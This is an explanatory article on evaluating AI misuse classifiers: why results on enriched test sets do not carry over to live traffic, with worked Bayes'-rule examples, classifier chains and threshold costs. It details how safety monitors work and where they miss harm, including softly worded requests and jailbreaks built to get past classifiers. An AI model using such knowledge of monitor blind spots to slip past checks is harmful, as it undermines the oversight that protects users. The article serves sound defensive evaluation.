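# Misuse classifiers under changing base rates: why results on enriched test sets do not carry over to live traffic

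## What a misuse classifier is and how it is tested

A misuse classifier is a machine-learning model that checks an AI system's traffic for harmful use. It takes in a request, a reply or a whole conversation and either flags it or lets it through. It is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the model it monitors. Companies that run large chatbots use misuse classifiers chiefly to catch people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, though the same technique works for hate speech, self-harm and fraud.

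Developers test a filter on a test set, a collection of items already labeled harmful or benign. Harmful items make up a third or more of many test sets but are rare in live traffic. A filter can do very well on the test set and poorly on live traffic, partly because of this difference in proportions and partly because of how testers find their harmful items.

### From a request to a verdict

The classifier gives each item a score, typically between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the item resembles the harmful examples from training. The developer picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it. Systems differ a good deal in how they handle flagged items.

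In the simplest arrangement, the system blocks the flagged item. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-step version for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches one of these subjects. If it does, a slower reasoning model places the reply in a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks replies in high-risk categories. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers passing through the network as it writes. When those look suspicious, the reply pauses until a separate check confirms the harm or clears the text.

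Anthropic often reroutes flagged requests instead of blocking them. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a request that triggers the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning instead of rerouting them.

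A flag can also count against the account. OpenAI may send accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and account termination among the possible results, along with the milder measure of adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply away from harm.

"Flagged" may mean different things within a single system, because one classifier can feed another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a chain, built at Anthropic. The first classifier uses little compute and screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute, and only a flag from the second leads to a refusal. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second classifier. A later version refused 0.05% of production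 traffic. Mistaking the 10% for a false-alarm rate would make the system look unusable, but escalation alone does not cause a refusal.

The two thresholds in that earlier version were also set using different data. The team set the first classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of attack examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system. They set the second classifier's threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

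### The two-by-two table

A classifier can be right or wrong when it flags an item, and also when it doesn't. Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 100 harmful and 100 benign items and gets the following (invented) result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 95 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Benign** | 2 (false positives) | 98 (true negatives) | 100 |
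| **Total** | 97 | 103 | 200 |

Some of the standard measures use one row at a time. *Sensitivity*, called recall in machine learning, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (95 of 100, or 95%). *Specificity* is the share of benign items that it leaves unflagged (98 of 100, or 98%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign items that it flags (2 of 100, or 2%), which always equals one minus specificity.

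The predictive values come from the columns. *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 95 of 97, or about 97.9%. *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged items that are benign, here 98 of 103, or about 95.1%. Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both fractions have 95 as the numerator. A developer can use sensitivity to see how much of the harm the filter catches, while a reviewer working through a queue of flags can use precision to see how much of the queue deserves attention.

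*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all items that are harmful, here 100 of 200, or 50%. The tester chose this figure by deciding how many harmful and harmless items to include.

Two summary figures also turn up often. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, in this case 193 of 200, or 96.5%. It is a poor guide when harm is rare: if one item in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, ran into this when they audited the human labels behind OpenAI's moderation filter. Plain agreement between labeller and auditor could climb arbitrarily high on the strength of all the harmless items, so they audited a selection weighted towards suspected harm and computed an F1 score on it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

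F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table above it comes to about 96.4%. The 98 true negatives play no part in it.

All of these figures except prevalence depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold moves items from the flagged column to the unflagged one in both rows, so false positives fall and misses rise. A sensitivity figure therefore means very little without the false-positive rate beside it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), for example, compares filters on a test set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and benign prompts. The filter Granite-Guardian caught 95.2% of the attacks but also flagged 64.5% of the benign prompts. A filter built on the language model DeBERTa erred in the other direction and missed 39% of the attacks.

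A developer may prefer one kind of error to the other. Anthropic reasons that a miss in biology could be catastrophic, so it gives its biology classifier a "safety margin", a band of content that the system reroutes even though it is very likely benign. At launch, this band included nearly all biology questions. In Anthropic's tests, a narrower classifier introduced in August 2026 rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests.

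### Why testers enrich their test sets

A tester needs harmful items to fill in the top row of the table, but ordinary traffic contains very few. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will hold about ten harmful requests, give or take three. If the classifier flags nine of the ten, its measured sensitivity is 90%. But a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one. With 1,000 harmful items, the uncertainty shrinks to about two percentage points either way, but finding that many by random sampling would mean drawing and labelling about a million requests. Rarer harms require even larger samples. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, or four in 10,000.

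The bottom row does not have this problem, because nearly everything in a random sample is benign and testers can measure false alarms on real traffic more or less directly. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which Cunningham's team later built on, researchers at Anthropic took 5,000 random conversations from the company's chat service and found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They measured detection on a separate, held-out collection of jailbreak attempts, some of which attackers had designed specifically to get past classifiers, so the detection figure describes performance on those attacks rather than on live traffic.

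A test set is *enriched* when harmful items are far more common in it than in live traffic. These items can come from red-teamers. A developer can also run an existing filter over a large pool of traffic and have people label whatever scores high, but this risks finding mainly the kinds of harm that the filter already detects. When Markov and colleagues labelled random samples of OpenAI's traffic, 3.4% had any undesired content. The share rose to about 40% when they used the current model to help select items, favouring those with high scores and those with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. The share with self-harm content rose from 0.09% to 1.85%. They were gathering training data, but the method works equally well for test sets.

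Where traffic contains no examples, a language model can write them. Developers' own test sets tend to combine all these sources. For the misuse monitor on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from production traffic with conversations supplied by its investigators, and added synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in production. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach to testing how the model itself handles cybersecurity requests. That test set favours challenging or ambiguous cases, including benign ones, and OpenAI warns against treating it as representative of production. The warning also matters for the bottom row. A benign item that resembles a harmful one, known as a *hard negative*, is much more likely to set off a false alarm than a request for a cake recipe, so a test set full of hard negatives will make a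 filter's false-alarm rate look higher than it would be for ordinary users.

### What public test sets contain

People outside these companies rely largely on public test sets, whose make-up varies widely. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares its own moderation tool with rival tools and lists the numbers of benign and harmful prompts in several of these sets.

| Test set | Benign | Harmful | Harmful share | Origin of the prompts |
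|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (test part with human labels) | 2,491 | 362 | 13% | Real users of a chatbot demo |
| OpenAI moderation set | 1,158 | 522 | 31% | Web text and model-written text |
| WildGuardTest | 946 | 810 | 46% | Model-written prompts |
| AegisSafetyTest | 126 | 233 | 65% | An earlier collection of annotators' prompts |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0 | 100 | 100% | Prompts that the set's makers wrote by hand |

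SimpleSafetyTests has no benign row, so it can measure sensitivity and nothing else. A filter that flagged every item would get full marks.

Of these five only ToxicChat consists of real traffic. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, sampled queries that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in March and April 2023. Among the 10,166 queries in the finished dataset, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts. (Toxicity is a broad label that takes in offensive language, so the 7.1% is no guide to how many people ask about weapons.)

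The share in the table is higher, at 13%, because of a labour-saving step. Lin's team ran much of the material through Perspective API, an existing toxicity scorer, and treated whatever scored very low as harmless without human review. In a trial, this screen missed only one of 48 toxic queries. They then scored models only on the human-labelled remainder, reasoning that the likely harmless part would have little or no effect on the assessment. That seems about right for recall and precision, since few filters would flag such bland text, but it is wrong for the false-positive rate. The step removes roughly 2,200 easy benign queries from the test half, close to half of the benign row, and so nearly doubles the measured false-positive rate of a filter that would have let all of them through. Even the one set drawn from real users is therefore mildly enriched, and its benign items are harder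 than average.

WildGuardTest contains no user traffic. Rao and colleagues had language models write harmful prompts, spread evenly across 13 kinds of harm, along with benign prompts on sensitive topics and hard negatives, such as a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. They then rewrote some of the harmful and benign prompts as jailbreaks, using tactics mined from real conversations. The makers therefore chose the *case mix*, meaning the make-up of the harmful or the benign items by type and difficulty, just as they chose the 46%. The reference labels, the verdicts a classifier is scored against, are also uncertain. Three people judged each item, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

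Markov and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation filter on production traffic as well as on the public OpenAI moderation set. They could not release the production set because of privacy and legal constraints, so the public set instead contains model-generated text and text from CommonCrawl, a large archive of web pages. The difference matters because they observed that models trained on public datasets do poorly on OpenAI's production traffic, where items are usually much longer.

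Both older sets are still in use. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger of the two open moderation models gets an F1 score of 82.9% on the 2022 moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat. The gap is hard to interpret because the sets differ in their share of harmful items, where their items come from and what their makers counted as harmful. Any of these differences could change an F1 score by a few points.

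The share of harmful requests changes much more when a developer moves a filter from a test set to live traffic than it does between two public test sets. A test set may be a third or a half harmful, while in live traffic harm might be one request in a thousand. Which of the figures measured on the test set still hold when the share changes?

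## Theory: what changes when only the share of harmful traffic changes

When only the share of harmful traffic changes, a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but its predictive values change. This assumes that the harmful and benign items in live traffic are each of the same kind as those in the test set, and that only their proportions differ. Real traffic never quite meets this assumption, but it is worth making at first because it separates the losses that follow from arithmetic from those that need another explanation.

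### Pure prevalence shift

Suppose a developer runs a filter on a very large number of harmful items and plots how often each score comes up. This gives a curve, f1(s), which bunches near 1 if the filter is any good. Benign items give another curve, f0(s), which bunches near 0. If p is the prevalence, the scores of all traffic taken together follow a blend of these curves:

f(s) = p × f1(s) + (1 − p) × f0(s)

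A *pure prevalence shift* is a change in p that leaves f1 and f0 unchanged. Moving from a test set with p = 0.5 to traffic with p = 0.001 is such a shift if nothing else changes.

Machine-learning researchers usually call this label shift, though *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it prior probability shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines it in terms of the items instead of the scores. Within each class, every item must be as likely to appear after the shift as before. In the paper's example, a program checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. About 0.1% of patients have the disease in August, and in January the program suddenly reports it in 5%. An outbreak can make more people ill without changing what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

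Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough is more likely to indicate pneumonia during an epidemic than in an ordinary month. Similarly, what an ambiguous question indicates depends on the share of harmful traffic. A question about growing bacteria may well come from an attacker in a test set that is half harmful, but in live traffic the same question most likely comes from a student.

Sensitivity is the share of f1 that lies above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of f0 that lies above it, so neither depends on p. Lipton and colleagues prove the general version in two lines. A fixed classifier's verdict depends on the true class only through the item, so if the distribution of items within a class stays the same, the distribution of verdicts does too. Rarity alone therefore does not raise the share of harmful items that a filter misses. A filter that misses 5% of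 harmful items in a half-harmful test set will also miss 5% when one request in 1,000 is harmful. If a filter caught 95% of harmful items in testing but catches only half in use, something other than p has changed.

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a tutorial for doctors, recommends treating sensitivity and specificity as stable but notes that they can vary with prevalence in practice. One reason is that the case mix can change even when each type of request stays the same. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) shows formally that if "benign" covers many types of request and their proportions change, f0 changes as well.

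### From Bayes' rule to the predictive values

Take N items. Of these, p × N are harmful, and the filter flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − p) × N are benign, and the filter flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and leaves Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence:

positive predictive value = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate]

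The same steps for the unflagged items give:

negative predictive value = (1 − p) × specificity / [(1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)]

The first formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the chance that a flag is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds that a flag is right = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / false-positive rate

This splits the answer into a part that depends on the traffic, p / (1 − p), and a part that depends on the filter and its threshold. The second part, called the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more likely the filter is to flag a harmful item than a benign one.

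The filter in the earlier two-by-two table had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so its likelihood ratio is 47.5. In a half-harmful test set, p / (1 − p) is 1, so the odds that a flag is right are 47.5 to 1, a probability of 97.9%. The live-traffic example uses the same filter and threshold on 10 million requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
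|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| **Benign** | 199,800 | 9,790,200 | 9,990,000 |
| **Total** | 209,300 | 9,790,700 | 10,000,000 |

The filter still catches 95% of harmful requests, but the odds that a flag is correct have dropped to 47.5:999, a positive predictive value of 4.5%. A reviewer would have to read about 22 flagged requests to find one harmful one. The filter distinguishes harmful from benign requests as well as it did in testing, but there are now 999 benign requests for every harmful one, and it wrongly flags 2% of them, or about 20.

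The negative predictive value rises, by contrast, from 95.1% to 99.995%, but this figure is close to worthless as evidence that the filter works. A filter that flagged nothing would score 99.9%, because 99.9% of all requests are benign. A filter that caught only half the harmful requests, with the same 2% false-positive rate, would let 5,000 of them through instead of 500 and still score 99.95%. All three values fall within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

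A fairer comparison is between the rate of harmful requests in unflagged traffic and the rate there would be without the filter. In the example, one unflagged request in about 19,600 is harmful, against one in 1,000 overall, which is roughly a twentyfold improvement. The filter still misses 500 harmful requests, though, and if they seek help with a biological weapon, that count matters more than any percentage of total traffic.

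### How good a filter has to be

The odds form can also be used to calculate the likelihood ratio needed for a target precision. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, did this for tools that predict which defendants will commit a violent offence if a US court releases them before trial. If 1% of defendants would do so, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its "high risk" labels to be right, and 891 for nine in ten. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the same formula gives 999 and 8,991.

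To reach a likelihood ratio of 999, a misuse classifier with 95% sensitivity would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 benign requests, about a twentieth of the 2% in the example. Raising sensitivity cannot substitute for lowering the false-positive rate. If the classifier caught every harmful request at the same false-positive rate, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 47.5 to 50, and its precision from 4.5% to 4.8%.

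When harm is rare, precision roughly follows the ratio of prevalence to false-positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and 8.3% when 0.1% are. At the lower attack rate, cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises precision to 47.4%.

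The other way to raise precision is to run the filter where harm is more common, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large money transfers. Chaining classifiers has a similar effect. Suppose the first classifier forwards 10% of traffic, as in one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, and that this 10% contains nearly all the harm. Prevalence among the forwarded items is close to 1% instead of 0.1%, so the second classifier needs a likelihood ratio of about 99, not 999, for half its flags to be correct. But the benign items that reach it are mostly hard negatives, so its false-positive rate will probably be higher than it would be on all traffic.

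Rescaling the scores does not make the flags more reliable. Many classifiers give scores meant to be read as probabilities, and a change in prevalence makes those probabilities wrong. Suppose half of a test set is harmful, and 90% of its items with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The odds that such an item is harmful are 9 to 1. In traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 9 to 999, and the same score of 0.9 now means a probability of about 0.9%. A developer can correct the scale, and should if anyone is going to read the scores. But Pollanen shows that any rescaling that keeps the items in the same order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at each corresponding threshold, and the same items are flagged.

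### Projecting precision from an enriched test set

Results from an enriched test set are therefore still usable if the developer converts them to live prevalence. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a formula that multiplies the true positives by live prevalence over test prevalence, multiplies the false positives by the live share of benign items over their test share, and recomputes precision from the weighted counts. For the test set with 95 true positives and 2 false positives, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998, and precision is again 4.5%.

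Some developers instead remove some of the harmful items from their test set so that its mix matches live traffic. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, argue against this, and they seem clearly right. Removing harmful items makes the estimate of sensitivity less certain and provides nothing that the formula does not. They recommend building the test set to measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate as precisely as possible, then calculating precision for any prevalence of interest.

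Small errors in the measured false-positive rate become large errors in the projected precision. If a classifier flags two of 100 benign items, its measured false-positive rate is 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 7%. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, with sensitivity held at 95%, the projected precision could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. A half-harmful test set of 200 items is therefore nearly useless for predicting precision in live traffic, even if we generously assume that its benign items are typical. Prevalence is usually uncertain too, so Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision against a range of prevalences instead of quoting one number.

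### Accuracy, F1 and the areas under two curves

Developers often report a single summary figure instead of giving sensitivity and the false-positive rate separately. The table below shows results for the example filter as harmful traffic becomes rarer, with sensitivity fixed at 95% and the false-positive rate at 2%.

| Harmful share | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Accuracy | F1 |
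|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 84.1% | 99.4% | 97.7% | 89.2% |
| 1% | 32.4% | 99.95% | 98.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 99.995% | 98.0% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.9995% | 98.0% | 0.9% |

As harmful traffic becomes rarer, accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with weights p and 1 − p, so it approaches the specificity, here 98%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example where accuracy stays at 60% while precision falls from 60% to 33%, but accuracy is constant there only because sensitivity and specificity are equal.

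F1 combines precision and recall, so it falls when precision falls. An F1 score from an enriched test set therefore depends on that set's share of harmful traffic as much as on the filter, and a filter that scores 96% there will score much lower in production.

Two further summaries cover all thresholds at once. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write both areas in a form that makes the role of prevalence visible. In each, the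 average runs over thresholds set at the scores of harmful items:

area under ROC curve = 1 − average of [false-positive rate]

area under precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [false-positive rate / share of all items flagged]

The area under the ROC curve does not depend on p, the share of traffic that is harmful, so it stays the same when only p changes. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on p both directly and through the share of all items flagged. It is in effect an average of precision across thresholds, so it changes as precision changes. The score expected from random guessing also depends on p. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that a random classifier scores 0.5 on a balanced set but only 0.09 when there are ten negatives for every positive.

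Suppose that harmful and benign scores follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold flags 95% of harmful traffic and 2% of benign traffic, as in the example. On a half-harmful test set, the ROC area and the precision-recall area are both about 0.996. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the ROC area is still 0.996 and the precision-recall area is about 0.67. A developer could not tell from either figure that only 4.5% of flags at the chosen threshold are right. The precision-recall area stays as high as 0.67 because it averages in stricter thresholds, at which precision is much higher.

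Researchers disagree about whether the area under the ROC curve or the precision-recall curve is the better guide when harm is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall plots because people tend to read high specificity as a sign that flags are reliable. Brabec and colleagues add that the ROC area can depend heavily on false-positive rates that nobody would accept in practice. McDermott and colleagues reject the general rule that the precision-recall area is better for rare classes, which they found many papers repeat without a citation. They prove that swapping a harmful item with a benign one scored just above it raises the ROC area by the same amount whatever their scores, but raises the precision-recall area more when their scores are high. They think the choice should depend on which mistakes matter and only a little on how rare harm is.

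That argument has some merit for misuse classifiers. If misses are the more serious error, the mistakes most worth fixing are harmful items with low scores, and fixing these raises the precision-recall area the least. But the dispute is mostly about choosing between models before anyone has decided how to use them. A deployed filter runs at one threshold, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate at that threshold are more useful to a developer than either area.

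### Which comparisons between filters carry over

The ranking of filters by precision carries over from a test set to live traffic, even though precision itself does not. For any filter, the odds that a flagged item is harmful equal p / (1 − p) times the filter's likelihood ratio, which is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. Two filters on the same traffic share the factor p / (1 − p), so the one with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher precision at every prevalence p, as long as neither threshold changes.

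A stricter filter that catches 70% of harmful items and flags 0.1% of benign ones has a likelihood ratio of 700, compared with 47.5 for the example filter.

| | Example filter (95%, 2%) | Stricter filter (70%, 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, half harmful | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Precision, one in 1,000 harmful | 4.5% | 41.2% |
| F1, half harmful | 96.4% | 82.3% |
| F1, one in 1,000 harmful | 8.7% | 51.9% |
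| Misses per 10 million requests | 500 | 3,000 |
| False alarms per 10 million requests | 199,800 | 9,990 |

The stricter filter has higher precision in both settings, although the gap on the test set is small enough to dismiss easily. The F1 ranking reverses between the two settings. Brabec and colleagues show that rankings by area under the precision-recall curve can also reverse, and they warn that researchers could pick the mix that favors their own method.

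The filter with the highest precision may not be the most useful one. The stricter filter raises 190,000 fewer false alarms but misses six times as much harm, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found the same tradeoff among tools that check scientific papers for made-up citations. The tools' ranking by precision barely changed when the assumed share of fake citations varied from 1% to 5%. But the independent tool with the highest precision, a Gemini model, caught less than half of the fakes, while a Claude model with lower precision caught 92%.

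### Axelsson's analysis of intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem 25 years before AI companies did. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (1999) argued that the limiting factor for such systems is their false alarm rate, not their ability to detect intruders. He published an expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

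The base-rate fallacy means judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

For his main argument he imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The site produces 1,000,000 log records a day. It faces perhaps two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, an estimate he took from an earlier study of attacks on a Unix system. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

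Axelsson put these numbers into the formula for positive predictive value given above. He found that the system would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. At that rate, 66% of alarms are correct if the system detects every intrusion, and 58% if it detects 70% of them. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so only about 2% of alarms are correct. He also pointed out that the negative predictive value can mislead, because with so few intrusions it stays near 100% however many the system misses. He called this the base-rate fallacy "in reverse".

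He then compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors, using the most favorable figure when a study gave a range. The best system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to one false alarm in 100,000. Several others had rates ten to a thousand times higher than he required. These comparisons are rough because he read some values off other people's graphs and rescaled others to fit his scenario. Axelsson also acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, that he treated all intrusions as one kind, and that no one had studied how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate.

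Axelsson's base rate is plausible for the gravest kinds of AI misuse but too low for common ones. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in four user prompts in 10,000, which is 20 times as frequent. AI traffic is also much larger. Axelsson grouped his records into 100,000 events a day, whereas The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes 133 million exchanges over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day, from Anthropic's contractors alone. He assumed two intrusions a day, while Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, though its bans cover every sort of policy violation, including use from unsupported regions. Scale does not affect precision, which depends only on proportions, but it does mean that one officer could not read all the alarms.

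AI companies have partly replaced that officer with software. When Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts for security incidents involving its own models, a first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed all the flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents the company already knew about. These were evaluation and training records, not user traffic, but they show that very low precision can be workable when the reviewer is a machine. Low precision is less workable when a flag triggers a block or a switch to a weaker model, because every false alarm then affects a user before anyone has reviewed it.

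Axelsson listed the unit of analysis among his open problems, and it is at least as much of a problem for AI. A developer may count requests, conversations or accounts, and each has its own prevalence and false-positive rate. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of benign requests and its errors are independent, a harmless user who sends 200 requests has a 98% chance of being flagged at least once. A false-positive rate measured on single requests therefore does not show how often a system flags innocent accounts.

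Axelsson's formula also assumes that the detection rate stays the same however many alarms are false. He did not expect this to hold once a person had to respond to the alarms. He guessed that if only a small share were genuine, the security officer would soon start ignoring them all, even at a site with few enough alarms to check every one.

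## Theory: how false alarms lead to more misses

When prevalence falls, sensitivity stays the same only if the threshold does too, and a large number of false alarms gives the operator good reason to raise it. The example filter, with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, flags 209,300 of 10 million live requests, and about 21 in 22 of those flags are wrong. If people review the flags, they spend nearly all their time on harmless requests. If the system blocks everything it flags, it blocks 199,800 legitimate requests. Raising the threshold is the easiest remedy because it needs no new model or data, but it lowers sensitivity.

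### What a higher threshold costs

Some developers start by choosing a false-positive rate and set the threshold to meet it. Cunningham and colleagues write that the original Constitutional Classifiers were less useful in live service because of their refusal rate and the 23% extra compute they required. In their own comparisons, they calibrated most of the classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. Fixing the false-positive rate in this way also determines each classifier's sensitivity.

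The two bell curves from the previous section, with their ROC area of about 0.996, show how much that might be. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, harmful scores follow one with mean 3.70, and both have a standard deviation of 1. (These scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1.) For a threshold t:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

sensitivity = Φ(3.70 − t)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The table gives results for 10 million requests, of which 10,000 are harmful.

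| Threshold | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 2% | 95% | 500 | 199,800 | 4.5% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 73% | 2,700 | 9,990 | 42% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 49% | 5,080 | 999 | 83% |

At the strictest setting, five out of six flags are correct, so reviewers see few false alarms. But the same classifier now misses ten times as many harmful items. This is one way a filter that caught 95% of harmful test items can miss half of the harmful traffic in use.

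The trade-off between false alarms and misses also gets worse as the threshold rises. Lowering the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.1% removes about 86 false alarms for each additional miss, but lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01% removes fewer than four. An operator who watches only precision will not notice this, because precision improves at both steps.

Fixed review capacity has the same effect. Suppose a team can read about 17,000 flags, roughly what the filter produces at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Benign traffic then grows tenfold while the number of harmful requests stays at 10,000. To keep the queue the same length, the operator has to raise the threshold to about 3.67, which lowers sensitivity from 73% to 51% and increases misses from 2,700 to about 4,900.

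These figures depend on the highest-scoring one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 benign requests, and real scores may not follow a bell curve that far out. A real filter could do better if most harmful requests are blatant and score far above anything benign, or worse if a small group of benign requests, such as security researchers' questions, scores as high as real attacks. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives an example of the second case. Qwen3Guard, an open moderation model, missed 164 of 344 softly worded harmful requests at a 2% false-positive rate. Bell curves of equal spread fitted to that result predict about 288 misses at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but Qwen3Guard missed all 344. Another model, gpt-oss-safeguard, gave so many scores close to 1 that numerical noise decided some verdicts at the 1% threshold.

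### The threshold that minimises cost

Whether a higher threshold is worth it depends on what each kind of error costs. Let a miss cost C_miss and a false alarm cost C_fa, and count correct decisions as free. If an item has probability q of being harmful, letting it through costs q × C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q) × C_fa. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when:

q ≥ C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

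Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version of this rule. He points out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably legitimate. Similarly, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a misuse classifier should flag anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. The severity of each error can also vary from item to item, so a system might reasonably use a lower threshold for biological weapons than for fraud.

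Prevalence enters the rule through q. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, q / (1 − q) equals p / (1 − p) multiplied by f1(s) / f0(s), which measures how much more common the score s is among harmful items than among benign ones. Substituting this gives a rule for scores:

flag when f1(s) / f0(s) ≥ (1 − p) / p × C_fa / C_miss

If the costs stay the same while p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the right-hand side becomes 999 times larger, so the best threshold rises. An operator who raises the threshold because harm is rare may be making no mistake at all. For the two bell curves, the best threshold works out as:

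t = 1.85 + ln[(1 − p) / p × C_fa / C_miss] / 3.70

When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this gives a threshold of 1.85 for a half-harmful test set and 3.72 for traffic in which one request in 1,000 is harmful. Sensitivity is 97% at the lower threshold and 49% at the higher one. On such traffic, missing about half the harmful requests is therefore the best policy for an operator who thinks a missed attack is no worse than a wrongly flagged homework question. The 0.1% false-positive rate is best if a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the original 2% is best if it is about 470 times as bad.

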